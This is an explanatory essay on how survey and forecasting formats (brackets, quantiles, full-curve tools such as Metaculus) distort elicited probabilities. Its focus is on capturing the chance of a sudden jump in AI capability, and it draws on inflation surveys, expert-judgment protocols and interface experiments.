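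Ding and Feldman call this a mostly successful replication with weaker effects. Unlike Fox and Rottenstreich, who paid out on the bets for some participants, they paid no one, which may have mattered. Both failures concerned the event with the smallest equal share, 1 in 30, which is relevant to AI forecasts.

Explicit brackets are closer to what an AI survey uses. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) tested them in five studies and found the pull for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities, still showed it. The two experiments in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that it persisted when people could give a range instead of a single probability.

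### Correcting for the pull

A researcher who knew w could undo the distortion by subtracting w/K from each answer and dividing by 1 − w, but w is unknown and probably varies with the person and the question. Clemen and Ulu propose a way around this in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*. Interior additivity means that adding a given range to another raises the judged probability by the same amount, whichever range it joins, as long as the two together don't cover every outcome. Their model of how people judge probabilities mixes evidence and equal shares, like the one above, and has this property.

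In the running example, the questioner could correct for the pull by dividing the outcomes into three ranges (below 8 hours, 8 to 32, and above 32) and asking a yes-or-no question about each range and each pair of ranges. Each question has two outcomes, so with w = 0.2 the pull adds 10 points to every answer. The forecaster says 23.8% for "above 8 hours" and 19.8% for "between 8 and 32". Subtracting the second answer from the first cancels the 10 points and leaves 4.0% for the range above 32. Similar subtractions give 66.2% for the range below 8 hours and 9.8% for the middle one. The three results add up to 80%, so 1 − w is 0.8, and dividing 4.0% by 0.8 gives the forecaster's belief of 5%.

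This method requires more questions and produces noisier estimates. If the forecaster's answer for "above 8 hours" is one point too high, the estimate for the tail rises from 5% to about 6%, a large error for a small probability. The method also requires w to stay the same across questions. Clemen and Ulu present evidence that the method works, but they describe it as preliminary.

### What happens when inflation surveys change their brackets

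Central banks have used bracket questions for decades to measure expectations of inflation, which is a continuous quantity, like a time horizon. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, randomly gave each of 1,301 Americans one of 13 versions of the New York Federal Reserve's inflation question. The standard scale is centred on zero. Respondents gave deflation an average probability of 36% when the scale was centred on −12%, and 3% when it was centred on +12%. Doubling the width of the brackets roughly doubled the average standard deviation of a respondent's forecast, from 3.1 to 6.1 percentage points, because respondents used about six brackets regardless of width.

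Many respondents may simply have been filling in the middle of whatever scale they saw. Another explanation is that they took the middle as a hint about what the designer considers normal. A respondent who knows little about inflation could reasonably do this, since the designer presumably knows more. But respondents gave a single best guess immediately afterwards, and shifting the scale had no significant effect on it. If they had learned something from the scale, they didn't use it in that guess.

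The experiment also gives a rough estimate of w. The standard scale has two of its ten brackets between −2% and 2%, and respondents gave that range a 13% probability. The probability rose to 17.3% when the experimenters split the two brackets into four, and to 20.5% when they split them into six. Both increases fit a w of about 0.32. Two other versions, which merged brackets in the middle of the scale, fit values of 0.36 and 0.53. All of these are higher than the 0.2 in the example above.

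The Bundesbank experiment suggests that such values may not apply to the tail. The shifted scale had two brackets for inflation above 12% where the old one had one, so a w of 0.32 would have raised the probability of that range by about three points. It rose by half a point, well within the margin of error. The range from 4% to 8% also went from one bracket to two, but it lay next to the middle of the new scale, and its probability rose by eight points. The German respondents used only about three brackets each. Someone who has ruled out a range may give it no probability however many brackets it contains. If so, the formula overstates the effect of splitting brackets on forecasters like the trend-only one.

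In November 2020, Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024, *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*) asked the same American households about inflation in two formats. In one, respondents assigned probabilities to the ten standard brackets, and in the other they chose their own low, medium and high inflation rates and gave each a probability. They put up to 33.5% on deflation when using the brackets, compared with 1.3% in their own scenarios. Five of the ten brackets describe deflation, so spreading probability equally across the brackets would have put 50% on it. Nearly 30% of respondents put some probability in every bracket, including deflation of more than 12%, which the United States last experienced in 1921.

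Boctor and colleagues had dropped everyone whose best guess was below −1%. This helps explain the low figure for the scenarios, but it makes the high figure for the brackets even odder. They conclude that scenarios may be the better format because they don't nudge people towards outcomes they would never have thought of. I would not treat the scenario answers as true, though.

About a quarter of the households effectively gave a single inflation rate, and roughly 40% of the combined probability was on inflation above 14%. Inflation was 1.2% at the time and reached 6.9% a year later. The two formats agreed better on unemployment, for which the brackets covered a wider range of plausible outcomes.

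Professional forecasters also respond to the width of the brackets. In 2014, the US Survey of Professional Forecasters halved its brackets for one measure of inflation, from one percentage point to half a point. Knüppel and Pavlova found that the uncertainty calculated from the answers fell by about a third. The survey left its brackets for two other measures of inflation alone, and uncertainty about those hardly moved. They describe the relationship as

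measured standard deviation = c × (bracket width)^γ

where c is a constant. If forecasters copied a fixed belief onto whatever scale they saw, γ would be 0. If they always filled the same number of brackets, it would be 1. The estimate is 0.56, and 0.5^0.56 is 0.68, hence the fall of a third.

Researchers will have to widen the brackets in AI surveys from time to time to keep up with progress. If AI forecasters behave like these economists, doubling the widths would make them look 47% more uncertain even if their beliefs stayed the same. Randomly assigning respondents to the old or new scale for one round would show how much of any change in reported uncertainty came from the scale.

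### The expert panel's scale of impact

For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panellists give the probability that AI will reach each level by 2040.

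In spring 2026, experts gave an average probability of 35% to Level 8 ("electricity"), 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers (34%, 23% and 8.5%). A question that asked only for the most likely level would have produced Level 8 and left out the combined 35% that experts gave to Levels 9 and 10.

The 11% that experts gave Level 10 is hard to interpret. If panellists divided their probability over all ten levels, an equal share would be 10%, so someone with no opinion would give nearly the same answer. The 11% may still be what the experts believe, but only a version of the question with a different number of levels could show that. The scale also measures impact, which is different from a capability jump. Fourteen years of steady progress could take AI to Level 9, while a sudden leap might not if few people used it.

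Averaging the levels also hides the tail. The mean expected level among experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Moving 20 percentage points from Level 7 to Level 8 would produce that rise, and so would moving 10 points from Level 8 to Level 10. Only the second change would raise the probability of the most extreme outcome.

### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

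The panel's first survey, in 2025, also had a question whose three brackets were scenarios instead of numbers, describing slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute reported that the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one a 23% chance.

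Yarrow Bouchard's forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate had no option that matched their view, and the label "slow" might make large advances seem like the minimum to expect. Bouchard wanted the lowest scenario to involve little or no progress.

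One of the report's authors replied that panellists chose the "best matching" scenario, so "slow" included anything slower. The author said that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. The question was not meant to capture extreme possibilities, and the author pointed to the impact scale and other questions for those. The author also said that some people had complained that AI had already achieved the slow scenario.

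The software part of Bouchard's objection now looks weak. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and the slow scenario requires success on only about half of eight-hour jobs. The objection to the household robots is still fair. The equal-shares model suggests that including the missing option would have had a modest effect. Going from three brackets to four lowers the rapid scenario's 23% by less than two points if w is 0.2, and by about four if w is 0.5. However, the model leaves out any effect of the labels, which the institute could measure only by trying different labels.

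A second, more damaging objection was that the institute had reported predicted vote shares as the chances of the scenarios. It had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. A respondent certain that 23% of the panel will vote "rapid" would answer 23%. Another, who sees a 23% chance that everybody will and a 77% chance that nobody will, would also answer 23% if they report the average, but only this second respondent has given a probability of rapid progress.

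The error can also inflate a small probability. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 5% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected vote share for "rapid" is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10% = 13.5%, nearly three times the panellist's probability.

The institute asked about votes because it can count them and reward accurate answers, whereas nobody can objectively settle which scenario came true. The author at first defended presenting the results as probabilities with a "best matching" qualifier. After further criticism from Bouchard and another forum writer, titotal, the institute changed the report by early December 2025. It now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. This describes the answers correctly, but finding the experts' probabilities for the scenarios would require a separate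 question.

### Markets with several brackets

A prediction market can divide an outcome into brackets by selling contracts that each pay $1 if the outcome falls in a particular bracket. If the contracts for the five brackets in the running example cost 42, 38, 11, 6 and 8 cents, the prices add up to $1.05, so dividing each by 1.05 turns them into probabilities of 40%, 36.2%, 10.5%, 5.7% and 7.6%. Running totals then give the market's cumulative distribution. Date brackets work the same way, except that the last one usually combines "later" with "never".

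Trading keeps the total price of the five contracts close to $1. If they cost 95 cents together, anyone could buy one of each for a sure 5-cent profit before fees. But this doesn't ensure that the dollar is divided correctly among the brackets, and mistakes in the tail are the least rewarding to correct. A trader who believes the top contract is worth 5 cents can sell it for 8, but has to put up the other 92 cents in case the jump happens. The expected profit is 3 cents, and the money is tied up until the end of next year. At 4% interest, 92 cents in a savings account would earn more than that in a year, without the risk.

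## Quantile questions and ranges that are too narrow

In a quantile question, the forecaster supplies the values, so there is no printed scale to suggest what is normal and no top bracket to obscure how large a jump the forecaster thinks is possible. The forecaster in the running example could give 32 hours or 3,200 hours as the 95% quantile. However, the usual sets of quantiles stop too early to capture an unlikely jump, and people place the outer quantiles much too close to their best guess.

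### Finding quantiles by halving

An interviewer often starts with the limits, asking for values that X is very unlikely to fall below or above. The forecaster in the running example might say 1 hour and 150 hours. The interviewer then asks for the median and can check it by offering a choice of bets. Someone whose median is 4.3 hours should not care whether a prize depends on X being above or below 4.3.

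The interviewer next asks the forecaster to suppose that X is above 4.3 hours and to name the length that X is then equally likely to fall above or below. The answer, 6.5 hours, is the 75% quantile. The same question about values below 4.3 hours gives the 25% quantile, 3.0 hours. Statisticians call this method of repeated halving "bisection".

Many interviews stop there. If the interviewer halves the top part twice more, the forecaster answers 10 hours (the 87.5% quantile) and then 26 hours (the 93.75% quantile). The trend-only forecaster, who has the same median but no jump in mind, answers 6.7, 9.2 and 11.8 hours for the 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% quantiles. The two forecasters are hard to tell apart until the last question.

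Starting with the limits is meant to stop people from fixing on a best guess. Block and Harper discuss the claim, made by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, that people start from such a guess and adjust too little. The evidence that order matters is mixed. Mandel and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, had 550 people give their best estimate either before or after a range, and the order made no difference to how well calibrated the ranges were. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, describe an experiment by Judith Selvidge that favours giving the limits last. If people were well calibrated, 2% of true values would fall outside their 1% and 99% quantiles. The figure was 16% when people started with those extremes and 8% when they gave the median and quartiles first.

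Some interviewers instead ask for two values that divide the possibilities into three equally likely parts. Experts then don't have to name a central number, but this doesn't reliably widen their ranges. Among 70 students at the US Defense Intelligence School, the middle third held 29% of the true answers to almanac questions, close to the correct 33%. But when 19 people estimated the populations of 23 countries, the middle third held only 16% of the true answers.

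### What the common sets leave out

The table gives the quantiles of both forecasters in hours.

| Quantile | Running example | Trend-only forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 75% | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| 95% | 32 | 12.7 |
| 99% | 78 | 20 |

Quartiles alone are misleading, because the forecaster who expects a possible jump has the narrower middle range. Thirds are misleading in the same way, at 3.4 and 5.5 hours for that forecaster and 3.2 and 5.7 for the other. The jump is barely visible in the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, because the 90% quantile of 12.7 hours is only slightly above the other forecaster's 10.0, and a reader would attribute the difference to a little extra caution. The 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles show the jump clearly.

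That set works only because the forecaster gives the jump a 10% chance. As a rough rule, a set whose highest quantile is q won't reveal a jump with a probability below 1 − q. If the forecaster gave the jump a 4% chance instead, the 95% quantile would drop from 32 hours to 12, close to the trend-only forecaster's. To detect a jump that unlikely, the researcher would need the 99% quantile, which people are notoriously bad at judging.

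Even the five-quantile set doesn't show how the 20% of probability between 6.5 and 32 hours is distributed, or how far the top 5% extends. Fitting a curve fills these gaps by assuming a shape for the distribution. In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by deleting two of the five quantiles that experts had given in past studies and trying to recover them from the other three. They used two kinds of curve, one of them very flexible, and neither could effectively predict the missing quantiles. A researcher who needs the 95% quantile for a decision therefore has to ask experts for it.

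### How narrow people's ranges are

Overprecision means giving ranges too narrow for the confidence attached to them. Researchers measure it with the hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the true value. A well-calibrated person's 90% ranges have a hit rate of 90%. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reports that the hit rate for 90% ranges is below 50% in typical experiments.

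Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa started this line of research with a 1969 Harvard draft, later published as *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*. Students who already knew the basics of decision analysis gave quantiles for unknown quantities, such as the proportion of respondents who preferred bourbon to Scotch. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, 46% of the true values in 880 answers fell outside the range between the 1% and 99% quantiles. Other students gave 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles, and 40% of the true values fell outside those. When asked for the "minimum" and "maximum" possible values, students gave ranges that missed 47% of the true values.

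In the running example, an error of that size would leave the jump out of the forecaster's stated range. If the 46% of misses split evenly between the two ends, the stated 99% quantile would really be a 77% quantile, and the forecaster would answer 6.8 hours instead of 78.

The range between the quartiles can also be too narrow. In two of Alpert and Raiffa's later groups, it held 33% of the true values when it should have held half. Urging people to check their answers doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment, 37 graduate students were told to make sure that their middle range captured half of the probability. Most of those who later discussed the check said it led them to narrow the range, and the students' 98% ranges missed the true value 47% of the time.

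People also give ranges that are too narrow when they have relevant data. Thomas Brown gave 31 people extensive historical figures for each of 14 quantities, including quarterly consumer prices over eight years, and their 98% ranges missed the true value 42% of the time. On 11 of the questions, using the lowest and highest past values as the range would have produced no misses. On the other three, the figures had only risen or only fallen, and extending the trend would have come close. Overprecise people can therefore miss ordinary outcomes, and an AI forecaster who has studied every benchmark chart may still give too narrow a range.

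Feedback helps people set better ranges. Alpert and Raiffa showed some students their results, told them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles" (fractile is another word for quantile), and gave them ten new questions. The share of true answers outside their ranges fell from 39% to 23% in two groups and from 21% to 9% in another. Weather forecasters, who learn every day how they did, can be almost perfectly calibrated. In two experiments on the next day's high temperature, 27% and 21% of outcomes fell outside ranges that should have excluded 25%. Forecasters of AI jumps get far less feedback, and most of it comes from years without a jump.

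### Why producing a range is harder than judging one

The psychologist Peter Juslin and his colleagues argue that overprecision can arise without any bias in how people think, because people recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) uses Burma's population as an example. Suppose someone recalls the populations of three other Asian countries and gives the smallest and largest as a range they are 100% sure contains Burma's. If Burma is a typical Asian country, it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four. It lies inside the range only if it ranks second or third, so the "100%" range has a hit rate of 50%. The paper's simulation with real data on 188 countries gave about the same figure.

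People avoid most of this error when they judge a range that somebody else has produced. They report the share of recalled countries whose values fall inside the range. A share based on three or four cases is noisy, but it is about right on average.

To test the idea, Hansson and colleagues had 20 students each produce 120 ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, at confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 100%. Another 20 students estimated the probability that each of those ranges was correct. The second group was overconfident by only about ten percentage points, significantly less than the first. When the second group then produced ranges of their own, they were about as overconfident as the first group, despite their practice at judging ranges.

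The theory implies that a panel's quantiles can leave out jumps entirely. Suppose one year in ten brings a jump and each forecaster on a panel recalls five past years. About 59% of them will recall no jump and base all their quantiles on the trend, so the median of the panel's 95% quantiles will leave the jump out. If the researcher asks for the probability of a jump instead, those forecasters will answer zero, but the others will answer 20% or more, and the panel's average will be 10%. This assumes that people recall years at random, but a dramatic year may come to mind more easily than a dull one.

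### Three ways to widen the range

Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman tried replacing the request for an 80% range with two questions. They asked for a number that the true value had a 90% chance of exceeding, and then for one that it had a 90% chance of falling below. The two questions define the same range but prompt people to think about each end in turn. According to Mandelkern, who helped write a forum post on the subject, ranges given in one go contained the true value 39% of the time and ranges built from separate ends did so 57% of the time, which is better but still well below 80%.

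In another procedure, experts give a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess without being assigned a confidence level, and then say how confident they are that the range contains the truth. A study quoted in the blog post *How To Survey Confidence* found that 80% ranges obtained this way contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which its researchers describe as substantially less overconfident than earlier results.

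*A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) replaced the range question with a bracket question. An algorithm then built a 90% range by starting with the most likely bracket and adding its neighbours until the total probability reached 90%.

In the first experiment, 103 Pittsburgh residents forecast the city's high temperature a month ahead in three formats. Ordinary 90% ranges contained the actual temperature 74% of the time, and so did ranges formed from separate 5% and 95% quantiles, so asking for each end separately gave no advantage here. Ranges calculated from brackets contained it 88% of the time. In the second experiment, 116 Americans forecast the temperature in Washington, and these rates were 29% for ordinary ranges and 74% for calculated ones. In the third, 334 people estimated when twentieth-century US presidents were first elected, and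 the rates were 54% and 77%. People who used the brackets first also gave wider ordinary ranges afterwards (21 years instead of 16).

The method raises hit rates, but it may not improve judgment. The calculated ranges were no better centred on the truth than the ordinary ones, and their width depended on the number and size of the brackets. Partition dependence would raise hit rates, because it moves probability outwards and so counteracts overprecision. If this is the cause, two errors are partly cancelling out, and a different set of brackets could change how much they cancel.

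For a jump, the final step also discards the most useful part of the answer, the upper tail. With the brackets from the running example, the algorithm takes everything below 8 hours (82.8%) and adds most of the next bracket to reach 90%. The range ends at 14.7 hours and leaves out the jump, even though the forecaster put 5% above 32 hours. A researcher interested in the tail should use the bracket probabilities instead of the range.

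### The Sheffield framework

Governments and companies that rely on expert judgment often use a fixed protocol so that others can review how the numbers were produced. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes the Sheffield framework, or SHELF, as one of the few actively developed tools for this. A facilitator, who knows about elicitation but need not know the subject, first reviews the evidence with a group of experts. Each expert then privately writes down limits, a median and either quartiles or thirds. The facilitator displays everyone's answers as curves and asks the experts to explain their differences. Finally, the group agrees on one distribution to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

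The facilitator also tells the experts what the agreed curve implies and asks whether they accept it. This step is particularly important for jumps. The quartiles in the running example are 3.0, 4.3 and 6.5 hours, and a lognormal curve that fits them has a 95% quantile of 11 hours. A forecaster who thinks that figure should be 32 hours can object only if the facilitator reads it out.

If the experts discuss their answers instead of just averaging them, someone with a good reason to expect a jump can persuade the others, but a confident majority can also talk that person out of it. Experiments offer little help in deciding which protocol to use. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* collected the available methods, ran its own controlled experiments, and found a lack of evidence behind the recommendations for almost every choice.

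### Cooke's classical model

The risk analyst Roger Cooke's classical model relies on test questions instead of agreement among experts. Experts give 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles for the quantities of interest and for about ten test questions from their own field, whose answers the researcher knows or will soon learn. Experts who do better on the test questions get more weight in the combined forecast.

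Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, sets out the scoring. The five quantiles create six intervals, which should contain the true values with probabilities

p = (0.05, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.05)

If s₁ to s₆ are the shares of the N true values that actually fall in each interval, the researcher calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

This is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, using the standard chi-square approximation with five degrees of freedom.

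Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. The first expert's six intervals contain 0, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 0 true values, so the formula gives 2.2 and the accuracy score is 0.82. The second expert is overprecise. Their intervals contain 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 3 true values, which puts half of the values outside the 90% range. The formula gives 11.2, and the score is 0.047. The researcher multiplies each score by a measure of how concentrated the expert's distributions are, and can exclude anyone whose accuracy score is below a cut-off. Concentration typically varies by less than a factor of three within a panel, so the weights usually depend mostly on accuracy. If these two experts are equally concentrated, the first gets almost 18 times as much weight.

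The model handles the far tail crudely. To turn quantiles into curves, the analyst takes the range of all the panel's answers and extends it by a chosen percentage to set outer limits. With an extension of 10%, a panel whose quantiles run from 1.5 to 32 hours gets an upper limit of about 35 hours. The forecaster in the running example puts 4.5% of the probability above that limit, but the combined forecast would put none there.

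### Whether ordinary test questions reveal skill at judging jumps

Test questions usually come from recent, well-measured events, and few of those are jumps. At the rate Grace found for large, robust jumps (1.4% of new data points), ten test questions would have a 13% chance of including at least one.

Detecting a range that is too narrow takes many questions. If the running example is correct and the trend-only forecaster is wrong, X will exceed that forecaster's 95% quantile (12.7 hours) 10% of the time instead of 5%. A researcher would need about 150 independent questions of the same kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. With ten questions, the two forecasters would probably get similar scores, and the trend-only forecaster might get slightly more weight for having a more concentrated distribution.

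Cooke accepts part of this. He writes that ten questions can identify only gross differences in performance, that researchers seldom observe the quantities of interest within the time frame of a study, and that the tails of expert judgments are "poorly constrained". But he argues that gross differences are common and persistent. He reviews 58 studies with 615 experts and 693 test questions. When researchers used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, performance weights were more accurate than equal weights in 45 of the studies. That test is lenient, so researchers also set the weights on some questions and checked them on the rest. Performance weights did better by a margin that would arise by chance about once in five million times.

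Cooke and his colleagues also tested whether good scores were luck. They randomly reassigned the answers within each panel a thousand times, which removed any lasting differences between experts. In most studies, experts' scores differed more in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, which is hard to explain if all the experts were equally skilled. Rongen and colleagues, including Cooke, rescored 49 of the studies with five measures of accuracy, and performance weights did better on all but one measure.

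This is good evidence that test questions can expose overprecision, and someone who is overprecise about ordinary quantities will probably be overprecise about AI too. It doesn't show that the best-scoring experts can tell a 2% chance of a jump from a 10% chance. In these studies, success on one set of questions predicted success on other questions from the same field, but a jump in AI may have causes that none of those questions cover.

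A researcher could add test questions about trends that did jump, including obscure ones whose outcomes the experts are unlikely to know. The test would still need a realistic share of steady trends. Otherwise, experts who forecast a jump every time would get the most weight.

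## Full curves and separate questions about the jump

When a forecaster gives only a few quantiles, the analyst has to guess what lies between and beyond them. In a full-curve question, the forecaster supplies the whole distribution, including the tail. The resulting curve depends heavily on the input tool, because every tool makes some shapes easy to enter and others awkward or impossible.

### Tools for entering a curve

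The simplest tool is a histogram built from chips. The screen shows a column for each range of values, and the forecaster distributes a fixed number of chips among the columns. With 20 chips, each worth 5%, the forecaster in the running example would put nine below 4 hours, eight between 4 and 8, two between 8 and 16, none between 16 and 32, and one above 32. The forecaster can see the shape of the distribution while building it. But someone who gives a 2% chance to the top column has to choose between 0% and 5%, so a question about jumps needs closer to 100 chips. The columns are also brackets, so partition dependence can affect the answer.

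Other tools start with a mathematical curve that the forecaster adjusts. *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions* describes one for inflation. Respondents give a minimum and a maximum, then use two sliders to set the mean and variance of a beta distribution, which lies between two fixed limits. A beta curve can lean to either side, but it can't have two peaks between its limits. If the forecaster in the running example set limits of 1 and 150 hours and matched the mean and variance of their belief, the curve would have a median of 1.5 hours instead of 4.3. The forecaster would presumably reject that curve, and would then have to give up part of the tail to get the peak right.

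Some tools let forecasters draw their own curves. The one in Swift Centre's *When a question is in Forecasting* opens with a logistic curve, which has a single hump like a bell curve but heavier tails. Forecasters can switch to a drawing editor to move individual points. If the curve runs past the edge of the question's range, they can enter the percentage that lies beyond it.

A forecaster can also add up several simple curves, each with its own weight. This suits the running example, which is a weighted sum of two curves. Finally, someone who has calculated a forecast with a program can upload the cumulative distribution as a list of numbers. Foretold.io, an open-source forecasting site, could store any cumulative distribution, according to *Introducing Foretold.io*.

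### How Metaculus records a distribution

Metaculus added numerical questions in December 2016. It explained in *Me-calculus* (2016) that users could spread a fixed amount of probability over a defined range, which they did by adjusting a single Gaussian (bell curve).

Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* announced a switch to the logistic curve, partly for its "slightly less punishing tail behavior". Suppose the forecaster in the running example works on a logarithmic scale and sets the middle half of the curve at 3.0 to 6.5 hours, which matches their belief. A Gaussian would then put 0.03% above 32 hours and a logistic curve would put 0.36%, but the forecaster believes the probability is 5%.

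The same update let question writers leave either end of the range open, so forecasters could put probability outside it. On a question about when something will happen, the space beyond the last date can stand for "never". But forecasters couldn't set the outside probability directly, because it was whatever part of their curve fell outside the range. If the range stopped at 16 hours, the logistic curve above would put 2.5% outside it, although the forecaster believes the probability is 8.6%. To reach 8.6% without moving the median, they would have to stretch the middle half of the curve to cover 2.3 to 7.9 hours, which would misstate the part of the distribution they know best.

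Metaculus later allowed up to five weighted curves. Metaculus' *New feature* explains that forecasters had found it very difficult to enter either fat tails or beliefs whose most likely values lay at opposite ends of the range. The forecaster in the running example can now enter both branches with their weights. They can also directly control the share of probability outside the range by moving one curve to the end of the range and adjusting its weight.

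The forecast's shape outside the range is still lost, as it is in an open top bracket. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site neither defines nor collects a density there, and that it scores an outcome beyond the range like a yes-or-no question. If the range in the running example stopped at 16 hours, the record would show 8.6% outside it, without distinguishing 17 hours from 170. If the forecaster thought a jump would lead to 320 hours instead of 32, that figure would be 10.2%. Real outcomes do land outside the range, as in a Metaculus question on the highest annualised core inflation in the United States in 2021, whose range ended at 6.5% and whose recorded answer is "> 6.5".

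A question writer can extend the range, but a wider range can prevent forecasters from entering the probabilities they believe. Metaculus stores a curve as the cumulative probability at 201 points, which makes 200 steps. Each step must hold between 0.005% and 20% of the probability, and an open upper end must have at least 0.1% beyond it. On an evenly spaced range from 0 to 200 hours, each step is one hour. The 168 steps above 32 hours and the open end must then hold at least 0.94% in total, so the trend-only forecaster can't enter 0.12%. The running example puts just under 20% between 3 and 4 hours, which fits in a one-hour step. If the range ran to 400 hours, each step would be two hours, and one of them would need 38%, which is above the 20% maximum.

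A logarithmic scale largely avoids both problems. A range from 1 to 256 hours has 25 steps per doubling, so the peak spreads over many steps, and the lowest probability a forecaster can assign to values above 32 hours falls to about 0.5%.

The site's summary table shows each forecaster's quartiles and the share outside the range. The quartiles in the running example look unremarkable, so if the range ended at 16 hours, the only sign of a jump in the table would be the 8.6% outside the range.

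### Experiments on input tools

It is hard to establish which tool gives the right answer. *Elicitation from different perspectives* (2022) points out that asking for a belief can prompt people to construct one, in which case there was no earlier belief to compare the answer with. Experimenters avoid this problem by showing people a distribution and asking them to reproduce it.

Daniel Goldstein and David Rothschild showed 619 adults 100 numbers between 1 and 10 in quick succession, then asked them to predict a new sample of 100 from the same source. Some built a histogram by placing 100 virtual balls in ten columns. Others gave quantiles by imagining the balls lined up from lowest to highest and stating the values of the 50th, the 90th and others. The stated quantiles were off by 2.1 on average, compared with 0.9 for quantiles read off the histograms. The gap was widest for the highest ball,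 where the stated quantiles had four times the error. Only about 40% of those asked for quantiles gave them in rising order, so some had clearly misunderstood the task, but even the correctly ordered answers had 26% more error than the histograms.

The histograms also largely avoided overprecision. Ranges meant to contain 80% of the numbers contained about 82% when the experimenters read them off the histograms, but 48% when they used the stated quantiles.

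*A Competition Among New Methods For Eliciting Probability Distributions* (Rothschild, Goldstein and Teschner) compared seven graphical tools with the traditional questions. The most complicated tools took less time and produced more accurate results.

These results may overstate how well graphical tools would work for forecasting AI. Goldstein and Rothschild's participants had seen the extremes a minute earlier and knew that no value could exceed 10. The task tested whether people can express a distribution they have just seen, whereas a forecaster considering a jump has to imagine values that no one has seen.

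Graphical tools also differ in accuracy. *Different methods elicit different belief distributions* (Hu and Simmons, 2024) reports ten preregistered studies with 14,553 people. Distribution Builder, a chip-placing tool, gave more accurate answers than sliders overall, but results were mixed when the true distribution was right-skewed, with a long tail of high values, as in the running example. People using sliders tended to start with the lowest brackets and put too much probability there, which leaves less for the tail.

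Crosetto and de Haan (2023), in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, tested four tools on 372 online workers. Each worker used one tool to copy 24 target distributions and had 15 or 45 seconds for each. If tᵢ is the target's probability for bracket i and pᵢ is the worker's, the accuracy score is

100 × (1 − Σ |pᵢ − tᵢ|)

A perfect copy scores 100 and a blank screen scores 0.

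| | Drawing with movable points | One slider per bracket | Typing numbers | Adjusting one bell-shaped curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, all targets | 61 | 49 | 43 | 47 |
| Accuracy, 7 brackets | 69 | 70 | 64 | 48 |
| Accuracy, 30 brackets | 52 | 26 | 20 | 48 |
| Accuracy, symmetric single hump | 70 | 45 | 41 | 60 |
| Accuracy, two humps | 54 | 50 | 43 | 37 |
| Difficulty, from 1 (low) to 7 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
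| Screens with little or no effort, out of 24 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 11.4 |

Drawing did better overall, mainly because it takes about the same effort for 30 brackets as for seven. With seven brackets, sliders did just as well. A tedious tool would hinder an expert who spends 20 minutes on a forecast less than a worker who has 15 seconds.

Crosetto and de Haan based their bell-shaped tool on the one on Metaculus, but they could not get the site's code, and their version had no extra components. It opened with a wide bell curve that earned users some money even if they left it alone, and many barely changed it. Only two of the 95 users made a real effort on almost every screen, and they copied the targets about as accurately as people who drew them.

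The same workers also forecast New York's high temperature for a day two weeks ahead. Because Crosetto and de Haan had assigned the tools at random, the four groups should have held similar beliefs. Yet the 95% interval for the average forecast was 23°F wide in the drawing group and 66°F wide in the typing group. About 7% of those who typed and 8.5% of those who used sliders put all their probability in one bracket, but nobody using the other two tools did. The workers were not paid for accuracy on this question, so some of the difference may reflect how much tedium they would tolerate.

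### Whether the first hump hides the second

A default curve could also affect what people believe they should say. A forecaster who sees a plausible bell curve may adjust only its centre and width, without considering whether to add a separate hump for a leap. Crosetto and de Haan suspect that opening their drawing tool with a ready-made curve would bias the answers.

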